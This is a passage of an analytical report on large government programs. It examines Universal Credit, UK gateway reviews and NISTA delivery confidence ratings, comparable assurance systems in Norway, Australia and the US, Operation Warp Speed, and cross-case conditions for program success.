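The system faced its hardest test in spring 2020, when new claims during the pandemic peaked at 18 times the normal rate, with almost a million in the first fortnight. The website slowed but never crashed, and the department said it made about 93 percent of payments on time. It had eased some security checks to keep payments on schedule, and fraud rose.

The policy's results are more mixed. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research organization, estimates that 9 percent of workers lose at least 70p of each extra pound they earn, compared with 26 percent under the old system. But the average loss per extra pound has barely changed. Nearly half of households gain under the new rules, and nearly a third lose. Early studies found that single people without children were 2 percentage points more likely to be in work during the six months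 after claiming than similar people on the old benefits. Researchers can no longer repeat the comparison because the department has stopped taking claims for the old benefits.

Universal Credit was also supposed to reduce fraud and error, yet the department estimated that it overpaid by 9.7 percent in 2024–25. The transfer from the old benefits was otherwise successful, but about a quarter of people on tax credits, two of the six old payments, never moved to Universal Credit, for reasons that are not fully explained. Some had too much in savings to qualify, and others had small awards and may have thought that claiming was not worth the trouble.

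In March 2025 government reviewers rated the program green for the first time, meaning they thought success was highly likely. A year later almost everyone had moved from the old benefits, and the department expected to transfer the final cases during 2026. NISTA (2026), the authority that now oversees the government's major projects portfolio, lists "Continuing the Move to Universal Credit" among 26 projects that left the portfolio in 2025–26 after delivering their objectives. Departments supply the data for this list, and ministers had revised the plan containing the program's objectives several times since 2010.

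## Independent reviews and delivery confidence ratings

Universal Credit's green rating in March 2025 came from a review system that Britain has used in some form since 2001. Outsiders examine a large government project at set points and rate it red, amber or green. Auditors often propose this kind of independent assurance as a sixth condition for success. Norway, Australia and the United States have built systems for the same purpose, and there is some evidence about how well each works.

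### From gateway reviews to NISTA

The Office of Government Commerce, a Treasury agency, introduced gateway reviews in 2001. The early reports were confidential advice to the project's senior responsible owner. This encouraged frankness, but it also let an owner ignore a bad report without anyone else knowing.

After auditors called for a compulsory system in 2010, the prime minister gave the new Major Projects Authority its mandate in January 2011. Every major project then had to plan its reviews in advance. The authority became part of the Infrastructure and Projects Authority (IPA) in 2016, and in April 2025 the IPA merged with another body to form the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA). According to NISTA's *Integrated Assurance Strategies and Integrated Assurance and Approval Plans* (2026), the Treasury will not normally approve a project that lacks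 a review plan or has not followed it.

NISTA oversees the Government Major Projects Portfolio, a list of central government's largest and riskiest projects. Projects usually joined it because they cost more than their department could approve alone, were novel or contentious, or needed a new law.

### How a gate review works

There are five numbered gates, and a Gate 0 for programs that reviewers can repeat as circumstances change.

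| Gate | When it happens | What reviewers ask |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Strategic assessment | At the start of a program, and again later | Does the program still fit the government's aims? |
| 1. Business justification | When the first business case is ready | Is there a good reason to do this? |
| 2. Delivery strategy | Before the department invites bids | Is the plan for buying and building it sound? |
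| 3. Investment decision | Before the department awards the contract | Is the project still needed, affordable and achievable? |
| 4. Readiness for service | Before the system goes live | Are the system and its users ready? |
| 5. Operations and benefits | After the system is in use | Is it producing the promised benefits? |

The review team includes civil servants and people from the private sector. According to NISTA's *Becoming an Assurance Reviewer for the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority* (2026), the leader of a high-risk review should be a peer of the owner and have about ten years' relevant experience, and the other members should have about eight.

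NISTA's *Undertaking Project and Programme Assurance Reviews* (2026) describes how reviews are conducted. The reviewers first hold a planning meeting of about three hours with the project team to agree on which documents to read and whom to interview. At Gate 3, the documents include the full business case, the draft contract, the risk plans and the bidders' proposals. The interviews are confidential, and reviewers do not attribute comments to anyone. The reviewers normally meet the owner at the end of each day to discuss their findings.

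The interviews and writing usually take less than a week. Northern Ireland uses a similar process, and its Department of Finance describes two days of interviews and a third for writing the report, with an extra day for complex projects. On the last day, the reviewers present a draft to the owner, who can correct factual errors but cannot negotiate the color rating.

A green rating means success looks highly likely and the project can proceed. Amber means success looks feasible but the project has significant problems, so it can proceed subject to conditions with deadlines. Red means success "appears to be unachievable," and reviewers recommend that the project not enter its next phase until it has dealt with the major problems.

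The reviewers advise but have no authority to stop a project. NISTA and the next review team always receive their report. NISTA also reports every red rating to the department's accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for its spending, and to officials in the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. A follow-up review should check the project's progress within eight to ten weeks.

Confidential interviews are probably the most valuable part of this process. Junior staff often know about a problem long before it appears in a progress report, as reviewers of Universal Credit found in 2013. The process is weaker at finding technical faults. NISTA tells reviewers to avoid going too far into detail, and a few days of interviews cannot replace checking a contractor's calculations, as engineers at Naval Reactors do. The project team also helps choose the documents and interviewees, so it has some chance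 to steer the review.

Documents are a particularly poor basis for reviewing projects that use iterative delivery, because the project plans change every few weeks. NISTA's *Guide on Assurance for Agile Delivery of Digital Services* (2026) therefore tells reviewers to rely more on observing teams and talking to them.

### The March 2026 ratings

Apart from gate reviews, every project in the portfolio receives a quarterly delivery confidence assessment, which uses the same three colors. NISTA publishes these ratings once a year. The table compares its latest figures with those for March 2025, which appear in *From transparency to transformation*, by APM, the British professional body for project managers.

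| Rating | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 14 percent | 29 projects (15 percent) |
| Amber | 63 percent | 109 projects (58 percent) |
| Red | 15 percent | 34 projects (18 percent) |
| Exempt from publication | 8 percent | 17 projects (9 percent) |
| Total | 213 projects | 189 projects |

The share of red projects rose by more than three percentage points between 2025 and 2026, and more than half of that increase came from the portfolio shrinking. The number of red projects rose from 31 to 34, but if it had stayed at 31, the share would still have risen to 16 percent. NISTA also attributes the change mainly to which projects joined and left the portfolio, so the increase does not show that projects were getting worse.

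The total number of green projects understates how many projects improved during the year. Eighteen went from amber to green and one went directly from red to green, but the total barely changed, partly because 17 green projects left.

Of the 42 projects that left the portfolio during the year, 26 reported that they had delivered their objectives, one was replaced by another project, eight no longer met the portfolio's criteria, and seven closed early. A portfolio that loses finished projects and gains new ones can look permanently troubled even if every project improves over its lifetime, because new projects tend to have more unresolved problems.

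Delivery confidence ratings are hard to compare over long periods because both the mix of projects and the rating scale have changed. In 2012, NAO's *Assurance for major projects* counted 39 of 205 projects (19 percent) rated red or amber-red, two of the five colors then in use. By June 2015, the share was 34 percent of 149 projects. NAO's *Delivering major projects in government* (2016) attributes the increase to riskier projects joining the portfolio. The current scale has only three colors, so some projects that would have been rated amber-red are now rated amber and others red.

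Many of the ratings are also self-assessments. The project's owner rates it each quarter, and NISTA substitutes its own rating only if it has actively supported or independently reviewed the project in the past six months. An owner who wants to keep the Treasury's confidence has a reason to choose amber over red. A good test for this bias would compare the owner's last rating of a project with the reviewers' rating of it a few weeks later. Comparing the owners' average rating with NISTA's would not measure the bias, because NISTA concentrates on troubled projects.

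Owners also change often. Of 73 programs that had been in the portfolio for four years by 2015, only four had kept the same owner throughout. A change in a program's color rating may therefore reflect a new owner's judgment rather than a change in the program itself.

### Whether the ratings predict anything

A rating is useful as a forecast if projects with bad ratings fail more often than projects with good ones. In 2016 the National Audit Office noted that the Major Projects Authority had not established a link between its reviewers' recommendations and how projects performed. The auditors concluded that if the authority's purpose was to improve the success rate, it could not yet prove that it had. NISTA's guide claims that the creation of the IPA that year significantly improved the success rate, but gives no figures.

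Anyone could test the ratings as forecasts, since IPA's *Annual Report on Major Projects 2018-19* includes each project's past ratings and NISTA's *Major projects data* links to later figures. One would take each project's rating at a fixed point, perhaps two years before its planned completion, and then check whether it delivered what it originally promised within, say, 10 percent of its original cost. Suppose the results for 100 projects looked like this invented example:

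| Rating two years before completion | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Amber or green | 16 | 64 | 80 |

In this example, 70 percent of red projects failed, compared with 20 percent of the others, so the rating does help predict failure. But it also produced six false alarms, which were red projects that succeeded, and missed 16 of the 30 failures. Counting amber as a warning would reduce the misses but cause many more false alarms. In March 2026, 83 percent of the projects with published ratings were amber or red, so a warning that included both would not help much in deciding where to send the best engineers.

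The published totals do not give all four numbers, but they set some limits on them. Of the 42 projects that left in 2025–26, three had red ratings and one was exempt. Seven closed early, so at least three of those were rated amber or green. These would be misses if early closure counted as failure, but it is a poor measure of failure because a minister may close a healthy project when the policy changes.

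Amber ratings are also hard to interpret for the projects that succeeded. Only 17 of the 42 projects were rated green, so at least eight of the 26 that delivered their objectives were rated amber or red, even allowing for the exempt project.

An older set of figures follows the same 56 projects from 2012 to 2015, so projects joining or leaving the group do not affect the comparison. The number rated red or amber-red rose from 12 to 17, and the number rated green or amber-green rose from 16 to 25. The number rated amber fell from 28 to 14, as one would expect if amber mainly means that nobody yet knows how a project will turn out. At least five of the 17 projects rated red or amber-red in 2015 had a better rating in 2012. However, these figures only compare ratings with other ratings, not with what the projects finally achieved.

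Outcomes are harder to find. NAO's *Projects leaving the Government Major Projects Portfolio* (2018) counted 302 projects that left the portfolio between April 2011 and September 2017, 176 of which had no exit review. Of the 48 projects NAO examined, 34 had delivered their intended outputs. According to The Construction Index's *Audit office calls for clearer checks on major projects*, one project left with the highest confidence rating after its target had changed, and its evaluators measured it only against the new target. Testing the ratings against revised targets would make them look more accurate than they are. NISTA has since committed to an exit review or equivalent for every project that leaves.

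Even with perfect data, ratings would be hard to judge by project outcomes, because reviews are supposed to change those outcomes. If a red rating leads the owner to fix the project, the project succeeds and the rating counts as a false alarm. A review system that rescued every red project would appear unable to predict failure. Measuring the effect of reviews would require comparing similar projects that did and did not receive them.

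### Norway, Australia and the United States

Norway's Ministry of Finance introduced external quality assurance for large state projects in 2000. Private consultants working for the ministry check a project's cost estimate before parliament approves the funding. Since 2005 they have also reviewed the choice of project earlier, while the cabinet can still pick a different solution or do nothing.

The consultants estimate a range of possible costs. Parliament usually approves a budget close to P85, the amount the consultants think has an 85 percent chance of being enough. The agency in charge gets a lower target, close to P50, which it has an even chance of meeting. If P50 is 1 billion kroner and P85 is 1.15 billion, the ministry holds the extra 150 million in reserve, and the agency must justify using it.

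A P85 estimate can be checked directly against results, unlike a British color rating. If the estimates are accurate and budgets follow them, about 15 percent of projects should exceed their budgets. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology found that about four-fifths of the first 40 completed projects stayed within budget, so about eight went over. The expected number was six, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

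This is good evidence that the estimates were realistic, but weaker evidence that the reviews reduced costs. A larger reserve makes an overrun less likely even if managers do nothing differently. Every project above the size limit is also reviewed, so there are no unreviewed projects of the same size to compare them with. Realistic estimates are still valuable because they allow parliament to reject a project whose true cost is too high.

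Australia based its gateway reviews on the British ones, and its Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) also collects confidence ratings for government technology projects. DTA's *Major Digital Projects Report 2026* covers 103 projects at 43 agencies, with a combined budget of more than A$9.7 billion. All projects in the top two tiers now have a rating, up from 52 percent in February 2024, according to DTA's *Improving transparency for Australians on the performance of digital projects*.

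More of Australia's ratings appear to be independent than Britain's. In 2025, according to DTA, about 80 percent of top-tier projects were rated independently and 18 percent rated themselves. The agency also commissioned guidance from the University of Sydney to help assessors rate projects consistently (DTA, 2024).

DTA's *How the Australian Government's digital projects are performing* reports that no top-tier project had the lowest rating in 2026. Either the most troubled projects had improved or closed, or assessors were reluctant to give the lowest rating. The ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right. Australia has shown that a government can get almost every agency to report. A useful system needs that reporting, but it does not prove that projects are more successful.

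On the IT Dashboard, a public website the US government launched in 2009, each agency's chief information officer rates the risk of the agency's major technology investments. In 2016 GAO assessed 95 of these investments itself. It rated the risk higher than the chief information officer had in 60 cases, the same in 22 and lower in 13. GAO may not always have been right, but honest disagreement would not usually be so one-sided. This is the most direct evidence from any of the four countries that officials rate their own projects too favorably.

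The White House budget office used the dashboard to choose troubled investments for review meetings called TechStats. It credited the meetings with saving billions of dollars, but GAO could not confirm the savings. The meetings may well have helped, particularly when they led an agency to cancel a failing system, but the evidence that they worked came from the people who ran them.

Of these systems, Norway's has the best evidence, mainly because its forecasts are specific enough to check against results. Britain could do the same with little extra work by asking reviewers to put a percentage next to each color rating. After several years, anyone could check whether projects given a 70 percent chance of success had succeeded about 70 percent of the time.

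### A smaller portfolio and an early warning tool

On April 1, 2026, NISTA cut the portfolio to 81 projects. Under the new rules in NISTA's *Government Major Projects Portfolio* (2026), a project must support a top government priority, have whole-life costs above £1 billion, and be among those that would benefit most from central support. The government can make exceptions for projects of particular strategic importance. Departments now oversee the other projects. NISTA argues that it can give better advice to fewer projects and that departments will be more clearly accountable.

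Alexander Budzier criticized the cut in a Construction Management article, *UK just dropped scores of major projects from central control*. He heads the consultancy Oxford Global Projects and sat on an advisory panel for NISTA's creation. He writes that most of the removed projects involve computer systems or public services, and that his firm's analysis found their risk of cost overruns comparable to building a nuclear power station. He says their budgets are smaller, but many departments lack the skill to manage such projects. He accepts that there is a good case for concentrating experts on the most important projects.

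The cut reduced the centrally overseen portfolio by 108 projects, from 189 on March 31 to 81. Budzier says that 132 projects lost central oversight because he counts from the portfolio's size a year before the cut, which was 213. The removed projects have not entirely lost independent review, because NISTA's accredited reviewers also work on departments' own high-risk projects. But a department that arranges the review of its own project has more influence over when it happens and what follows.

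His main point is still persuasive. Cost is a convenient way to choose projects for review but a poor measure of how likely they are to fail. HealthCare.gov, at $840 million by March 2014, would have fallen below a £1 billion threshold, yet a central reviewer with access to the White House might have been useful there.

Researchers could use the cut to study what central review achieves by comparing projects that cost slightly more than £1 billion with those that cost slightly less. The two groups would not be perfectly matched, since cost is only one of the criteria and departments might adjust their estimates to fall above or below the threshold. The comparison would still give better evidence than annual totals, which from 2027 will cover a very different portfolio.

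The government has also created a category for mega projects, which typically cost more than £10 billion and span several parliaments. The first three are the Sizewell C nuclear power station, the HS2 railway and the Dreadnought nuclear submarines. A Mega Project Decision Panel makes investment decisions, with advice from the most senior review leaders. NISTA says the category will let it support projects across several spending periods, which could make their funding more stable if the Treasury commits the money.

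NISTA's new Early Warning System uses AI to flag projects that are likely to turn red, based on data that departments already submit. NISTA says the tool has already been helpful, especially for projects it is not actively monitoring, but its annual report gives no accuracy figures. Because the tool is trained to predict ratings rather than actual failures, it would learn to rate failing projects amber if their owners tend to do so. NISTA could check for this by using projects' final costs and dates to count the tool's false alarms and misses.

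### Review and the authority of the program head

Critics of reviews can point to Schriever's missile program, which sped up after he removed most of the outside approvals it needed. British project heads submit data every quarter and prepare for gate reviews, on top of internal audits, technical checks and visits from the National Audit Office. NISTA's own guidance warns of "assurance overload." The reviewers are formally advisers, but the NISTA review toolkit notes that the Treasury often requires a review before it approves a project, so a red rating can delay funding.

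Reviews could also discourage risks that difficult projects need to take. When the plutonium gun design failed in July 1944, a modern review team could fairly have rated the Manhattan Project red and recommended holding it back. A review might have supported Oppenheimer's quick switch to implosion, but waiting for one would have delayed the switch.

Defenders of reviews can reply that a few days of questions at each gate differs greatly from a permanent committee with a veto. An insulated program head may also be the last to hear bad news, a risk Schriever himself recognized.

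Reviewers can also help a program head who lacks Schriever's access to top officials. NISTA asks them to list "blockers," serious obstacles outside the project's control, and to suggest who could remove them. The unfinished insurance rules would have been an obvious blocker for HealthCare.gov, and a review team could have taken the problem directly to senior officials.

Reviews therefore weaken a program head mainly when they add to other approvals rather than replace them. Schriever's two budget committees replaced many separate offices, whereas most British projects must still satisfy their department, NISTA and the Treasury. The Mega Project Decision Panel could combine some of these approvals, but only if the bodies that now give them separately accept its decision.

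## Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed was the American program to develop, manufacture and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. The government announced it on May 15, 2020, and vaccination of the public began on December 14. A new vaccine usually takes ten years or more. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues report in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* that the program's designers modeled it on the Manhattan Project. Unlike that project, Warp Speed left most of the invention and all of the production to private firms.

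### Two departments and one board

The White House had a coronavirus task force under Vice President Mike Pence. Paul Mango, a senior health official, told Government Executive (2022) that the task force sometimes needed weeks to reach a decision. Officials therefore created a separate board for the vaccine program. Alex Azar, the secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), and Mark Esper, the secretary of defense, co-chaired it.

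Moncef Slaoui and Army General Gustave Perna ran the program under this board. Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, was chief adviser and led the scientific side. Perna was chief operating officer. According to D'Souza and colleagues, the two men could make most decisions without asking permission and could coordinate other agencies' work. In Statecraft's *How to Replicate Operation Warp Speed*, Azar says the structure was meant to protect Slaoui and Perna from political and bureaucratic interference.

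They also avoided most ordinary purchasing rules by using "other transaction" agreements, whose terms the two sides negotiate for each project. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that these agreements covered about $8.8 billion of the roughly $13 billion committed by the end of 2020.

Azar told his team not to worry about money, because the government had already spent $2 trillion on pandemic relief. Congress had directed almost $10 billion to the effort through relief laws, and HHS could draw on other flexible funds. Azar thinks White House budget officials would have blocked a separate request to Congress, for fear that legislators would add unrelated spending to it.

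### Six candidates of three types

Companies and laboratories were working on more than 100 vaccines. Officials chose 14, planned to narrow them to about seven, and finally gave large contracts for six. Each candidate needed promising data from animals or early human trials and had to be ready to enter a large trial between July and November 2020. Its maker also had to show that it could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

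The program sought two candidates from each of four types of vaccine, but the six it chose came from three types. All six prompt the immune system to recognize the spike protein on the surface of the virus. An mRNA vaccine, a type that had never been licensed before, gives cells genetic instructions for making the protein. A viral-vector vaccine carries similar instructions inside a harmless virus, and a protein vaccine contains the spike protein itself.

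| Company | Type | First production order, for 100 million doses | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | Authorized December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion, plus a bonus for early authorization | Authorized December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | $1 billion | Authorized February 27, 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Authorized in July 2022 |
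| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | Never authorized |
| Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline | Protein | $1.8 billion | Never authorized |

AstraZeneca's vaccine went into wide use in other countries, so it failed only as a source of doses for the United States. Sanofi fell behind after disappointing results in its early trial. By April 2021 the government had agreed to buy 1.2 billion doses, a third of them from these two companies.

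Operation Warp Speed developed six vaccine candidates in parallel, following the wartime pattern. If each had a one in three chance of success, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 91 percent of the time. But the chances were not independent, because all six candidates targeted the spike protein. If immunity to that protein had not protected people, all six would probably have failed. Using several types of vaccine mainly protected the program against problems with a particular technology or factory.

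The contracts divided the financial risk in two ways, as GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) explains. Pfizer agreed to a fixed price of $19.50 a dose and would receive nothing until regulators authorized the vaccine and it delivered the doses. The other five companies received payments as they reached milestones, even before authorization, and the government could end their contracts if a vaccine failed. They also received money for development. (The Congressional Research Service (2020) lists AstraZeneca and Novavax as receiving only purchase money, but GAO examined the contracts themselves.)

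Azar says the idea for the program grew out of a half-billion-dollar HHS grant to a drug company. Such grants set no price, quantity or delivery date, whereas purchase contracts could set all three.

Companies saved time by overlapping steps they normally take in sequence. One company told GAO that it might usually spend six months reviewing mid-stage trial results before starting a large trial, but this time the review took three weeks. Factories also began large-scale production while the trials were still running. This overlap, known as concurrency, has harmed many weapons programs, but here a mistake was easier to contain. If a vaccine failed its trial, the government could throw away the doses and lose only money, whereas a navy that starts building a ship too early may have to rebuild it.

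### What the government kept in its own hands

Companies normally choose their own trial protocols, but under Warp Speed, according to HHS's *Fact Sheet*, the federal government oversaw the protocols. Government scientists and the companies agreed on common endpoints, the outcomes each trial would measure, so that officials could compare the vaccines. Each large trial had a target of 30,000 to 50,000 participants, and planners used epidemic forecasts to choose sites where infections would accumulate quickly.

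The government also controlled who got scarce materials. By December 2020, officials had used the Defense Production Act, which lets agencies put their orders ahead of other customers', to give priority to 18 supply contracts. This helped the vaccine makers but began to crowd out producers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine.

Military staff managed much of the logistics. They tracked shipments, secured more than a billion needles and syringes, and rehearsed distribution with the states. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions, and the State Department sped up visas for technicians. The government mostly used an existing contract with the distributor McKesson for delivery, while Pfizer shipped its own doses.

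The companies kept nearly all the patents and manufacturing knowledge. Five accepted a clause that could require them to license their vaccine to another manufacturer if they stopped making it, but Pfizer refused it. The clause did not apply if a company had quality problems or raised its price. Officials expected competition among several vaccines to keep prices down.

### An efficacy test set in advance

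The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided whether each vaccine was good enough to use. According to the Wikipedia article *Operation Warp Speed*, it announced on June 30, 2020 that a vaccine had to be at least 50 percent effective. The program's first large trials began four weeks later, so the FDA could not have chosen the threshold to fit their results.

Efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine reduces the risk of disease. Suppose 15,000 people receive a vaccine and 15,000 receive a placebo, an injection with no active ingredient. If 100 people in the placebo group fall ill and only 5 in the vaccine group do, the efficacy is 95 percent. If 50 in the vaccine group fell ill, the efficacy would be 50 percent, the FDA's minimum. *Covid-19 Vaccine Trials* (2022) describes how a monitoring board compares the two groups at points chosen beforehand.

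Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines both showed about 95 percent efficacy, and the FDA authorized them after a median of two months of safety follow-up. GAO concluded that the companies generally followed the traditional development process, with some adaptations.

The FDA was not fully independent of the program, because it is part of HHS and Azar oversaw both. The agency's published threshold, the monitoring boards and an outside advisory committee made it harder to approve a weak vaccine for political reasons. But the first two decisions did not seriously test the FDA's independence, because both vaccines had efficacy near 95 percent. Better evidence of its independence came in April 2021, when the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing Janssen's vaccine after six reports of a rare type of blood clot.

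### Missed delivery targets

The program met its scientific goal but missed its production goal. In a June fact sheet, *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020), HHS promised 300 million doses by January 2021. By December, HHS had changed the wording to 300 million doses "with the initial doses available by January 2021." Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury calls too optimistic by an order of magnitude. General Perna's Senate testimony, *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* (2021), puts the figure for that date at just over 20 million.

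By January 31, 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the original target and 32 percent of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna owed by the end of March. Production then accelerated, and the total reached 226 million by March 29. Janssen made only a small share of these doses, so Pfizer and Moderna had probably delivered their 200 million on time.

GAO attributes the slow start to shortages of factory capacity, materials and skilled workers. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually arrived within a week.

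Perna told senators that administering the doses was outside the operation's mission. In early 2021, health officials and medical groups told GAO that states often did not know how many doses they would receive or when. Some local health departments had no part in the federal planning. In January, Azar widened the recommended priority groups before more doses were available. In September 2020, GAO had called for a national plan with clear coordination. Like many programs, Warp Speed defined its job as delivering a product, although the public benefit depended on people using it.

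### Would the vaccines have come anyway?

D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccines funded by the program prevented 235,000 deaths in the United States in their first ten months. That figure reflects the total effect of the vaccines, but the program's contribution is limited to the doses that arrived sooner because of it.

The vaccine makers could draw on a decade of publicly funded research into coronaviruses and methods of delivering mRNA and stabilizing proteins. DARPA had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its mRNA technology, and government scientists helped create the company's COVID-19 vaccine. Janssen had already used its viral vector in an Ebola vaccine. Every company told GAO that earlier experience with its type of vaccine had helped it move faster.

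A vaccine also had a good chance of working because most people recovered from the virus, which showed that the immune system could defeat it. Azar describes the program as "about execution," not discovery, and argues that the same approach would not work for Alzheimer's disease until scientists understand its cause.

In a paper quoted by Econlib's *Lincicome on Industrial Policy*, Scott Lincicome and Huan Zhu of the libertarian Cato Institute argue that Pfizer's success is the hardest fact for the program's admirers to explain. BioNTech, a German company that had worked on mRNA vaccines for years, teamed up with Pfizer before Warp Speed existed. Pfizer signed its American purchase contract on July 22, 2020, five days before its large trial began. The order may have encouraged Pfizer to expand production, but it can hardly have created the vaccine.

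David Adler takes the opposite view in American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed*, calling the program a triumph of industrial policy. Moderna is better evidence for his case than Pfizer. It received federal money for its trials and factories, and as of April 2021 it was due to supply as many doses as Pfizer by the end of May. Without the program, the United States would probably have had the first vaccine at about the same time but fewer doses in the following months.

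D'Souza and colleagues cite a forecast that the pandemic would cost the country $26 billion a day, compared with a program budget of about $18 billion. Vaccines reduce that harm gradually, so delivering them a day earlier would not have saved the full $26 billion, but delivering them a few weeks earlier could easily have repaid the spending.

### Borrowed expertise and the other conditions

Warp Speed had a measurable goal, although HHS made the deadline less firm. Its leaders were well insulated and had enough money for the short time the program ran. The program fits the condition of iterative delivery less well, because nobody could release a partly working vaccine to the public. But its trials began with small groups of volunteers, which also exposed faults before millions of people were at risk.

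The evidence on in-house expertise is mixed. The government employed scientists who could help design a vaccine and regulators who could judge one, but it lacked the factories and manufacturing knowledge to produce one. HHS was also weak in logistics and purchasing, according to Azar, so it relied on a team of about 100 service members and civilians from the Defense Department.

Slaoui brought knowledge of the drug industry that the government lacked, but he also had conflicts of interest. According to KFF Health News' *How Pharma Money Colors Operation Warp Speed's Quest to Defeat COVID*, he was on Moderna's board when the company won roughly half a billion dollars in federal funding, a month before he joined the program. Schriever's missile office had faced a similar problem with Ramo-Wooldridge, because the people who understood the technology best also had a stake in it.

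The government's knowledge of production depended on its contracts. Five companies let officials into their factories to see problems for themselves, but Pfizer, which had taken no development money, did not. In late 2020, Pfizer cut its forecast of worldwide output for the year from 100 million doses to 50 million. The program was counting on the company for more than two-thirds of its vaccines in that period. Mango told NPR (2021) that Pfizer had concealed the cut from HHS, while Pfizer said it had been fully transparent. Even if Pfizer's account is correct, access to its factories would have made officials less dependent on its forecasts.

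Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, suggests in Citeline's *Pfizer's Arms-Length Attitude Toward Operation Warp Speed* that officials put obstacles in the company's way, or were slow to remove them, because it had refused their money.

The program's temporary team was also difficult to keep together. D'Souza and colleagues write that the operation lasted less than a year before reverting to more ordinary bureaucracy, and that the government then struggled to coordinate vaccines for new variants. The Biden administration tried to build the logistics skills inside HHS. Azar opposes this because he thinks such a team would lose its skills between emergencies, whereas the military uses them every day. He prefers a standing plan for borrowing military staff, because the 2020 arrangement depended partly on his friendship with Esper.

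## The conditions compared across the cases and in large samples

Operation Warp Speed had a clear goal, insulated leaders and enough money, and it produced an authorized vaccine in seven months. The first version of Universal Credit also had enough money but met none of the other conditions fully, and the department largely abandoned it. The table compares all the cases on the same conditions. HealthCare.gov and Universal Credit have two rows each because their management changed partway through. "Tests only" marks programs that had no useful small version to release and learned from prototypes or trials instead.

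| Program | Measurable goal | Insulated leadership | Stable funding | In-house expertise | Iterative delivery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Tests only | Working bombs, far above the first cost estimates |
| Atlas and Titan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Tests only | Atlas in service within five years, unreliable at first |
| Polaris | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | First patrol about three years early |
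| Naval Reactors | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Tests only | Reliable reactors, but a large overrun on a building |
| Fifth Generation | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | A prototype that industry did not want |
| Strategic Computing | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Missed its main goal |
| HealthCare.gov, to launch | Partly | No | Yes | No | In name only | Failed on the first day |
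| HealthCare.gov, repair | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Worked for most users after two months |
| Universal Credit, 2010–13 | Partly | No | Yes | No | In name only | Largely abandoned |
| Universal Credit, from 2013 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | In use nationally, years late |
| Sentinel, to 2024 | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | 81 percent over its baseline |
| Operation Warp Speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Tests only | Vaccines within a year, but too few doses at first |

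The entries are judgments made with hindsight. A bigger problem is that some conditions tended to occur together. The Manhattan Project, Atlas and Titan, Polaris and Warp Speed each had a measurable goal, an insulated leader and steady money, because a war, the Soviet threat or a pandemic produced all three conditions. These cases cannot show which condition mattered most. Finding that out requires larger samples, or comparisons between programs that differ in only one respect.

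### Nine factors from seven successful systems

GAO's *Critical Factors Underlying Successful Major Acquisitions* (2011) lists what successful federal computer systems had in common. Officials at each of seven departments named the major system that had best met its goals for cost, schedule, scope and performance. GAO then asked the people responsible for each system why it had succeeded, and reported every factor cited for at least three of the seven.

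Nine factors passed this test. Officials for all seven systems credited active engagement with the people and offices that had an interest in the result. The other eight factors were skilled program staff, support from senior executives, users who helped set the requirements, users who tested the system before formally accepting it, stable staffing, ranked requirements, regular communication with the main contractor, and sufficient funding.

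Several of the nine factors resemble the five conditions, but GAO did not compare successful systems with failed ones, so failed systems may have shared these factors. The report describes some troubled programs as background, including a scheduling system for veterans' clinics that cost $127 million over nine years and delivered none of its planned capabilities. But GAO did not score those programs on the nine factors. It also relied on officials' explanations of their own success and warned that the factors would not guarantee success elsewhere.

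One of the seven successes, the Internal Revenue Service's Customer Account Data Engine 2 (CADE 2), later fell years behind schedule. The IRS began developing CADE 2 in 2009 to replace its main database of individual taxpayers, which dates from the 1960s. The program was only about two years old when officials named it a success. Nextgov's *A 60-year-old IRS IT system won't finish modernizing until 2030* (2021) reports that a key milestone had slipped from 2014 to 2023. CADE 2 had still cost less than expected in 2020 and had met most of its performance goals for two years, so meeting annual targets did not mean the program was on schedule.

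The IRS then suspended two projects essential to replacing the old database and moved their staff to other work, which left the 2030 date in doubt, according to GAO. In 2025 the IRS paused or canceled many other modernization projects, as GAO later reported, and its technology department lost 31 percent of its staff, according to MeriTalk. The IRS may still finish the job another way, since ExecutiveGov's *IG Report Highlights Lack of Plans for Replacing Legacy Systems at IRS* describes tests of a new processing engine that could replace the database. Engagement with stakeholders, the only factor that officials for all seven systems cited, did not keep CADE 2 on schedule.

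### Measurable goals

Six of the seven successful cases in the table had a goal that an outsider could check. The exception, Universal Credit after 2013, reached national use even though ministers kept revising the plan. Sentinel has a clear purpose, but its cost still rose by 81 percent. A measurable goal is therefore neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for success.

The pattern may also partly reflect the kind of task. A program with a vague goal may fail because the problem is poorly understood, as machine intelligence was in the 1980s, and a more specific goal would not make the problem easier.

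Goal clarity is hard to measure, so larger samples provide only indirect evidence about it. In *Challenges and Best Practices of Managing Government Projects and Programs*, Kwak, Liu and colleagues (2014) studied 39 public megaprojects and programs in the United States, Australia and Britain, which took 8.8 years and cost $13 billion on average. They used audit reports and other public documents to see whether standard management practices, such as formal planning, cost estimating and risk management, were associated with better performance.

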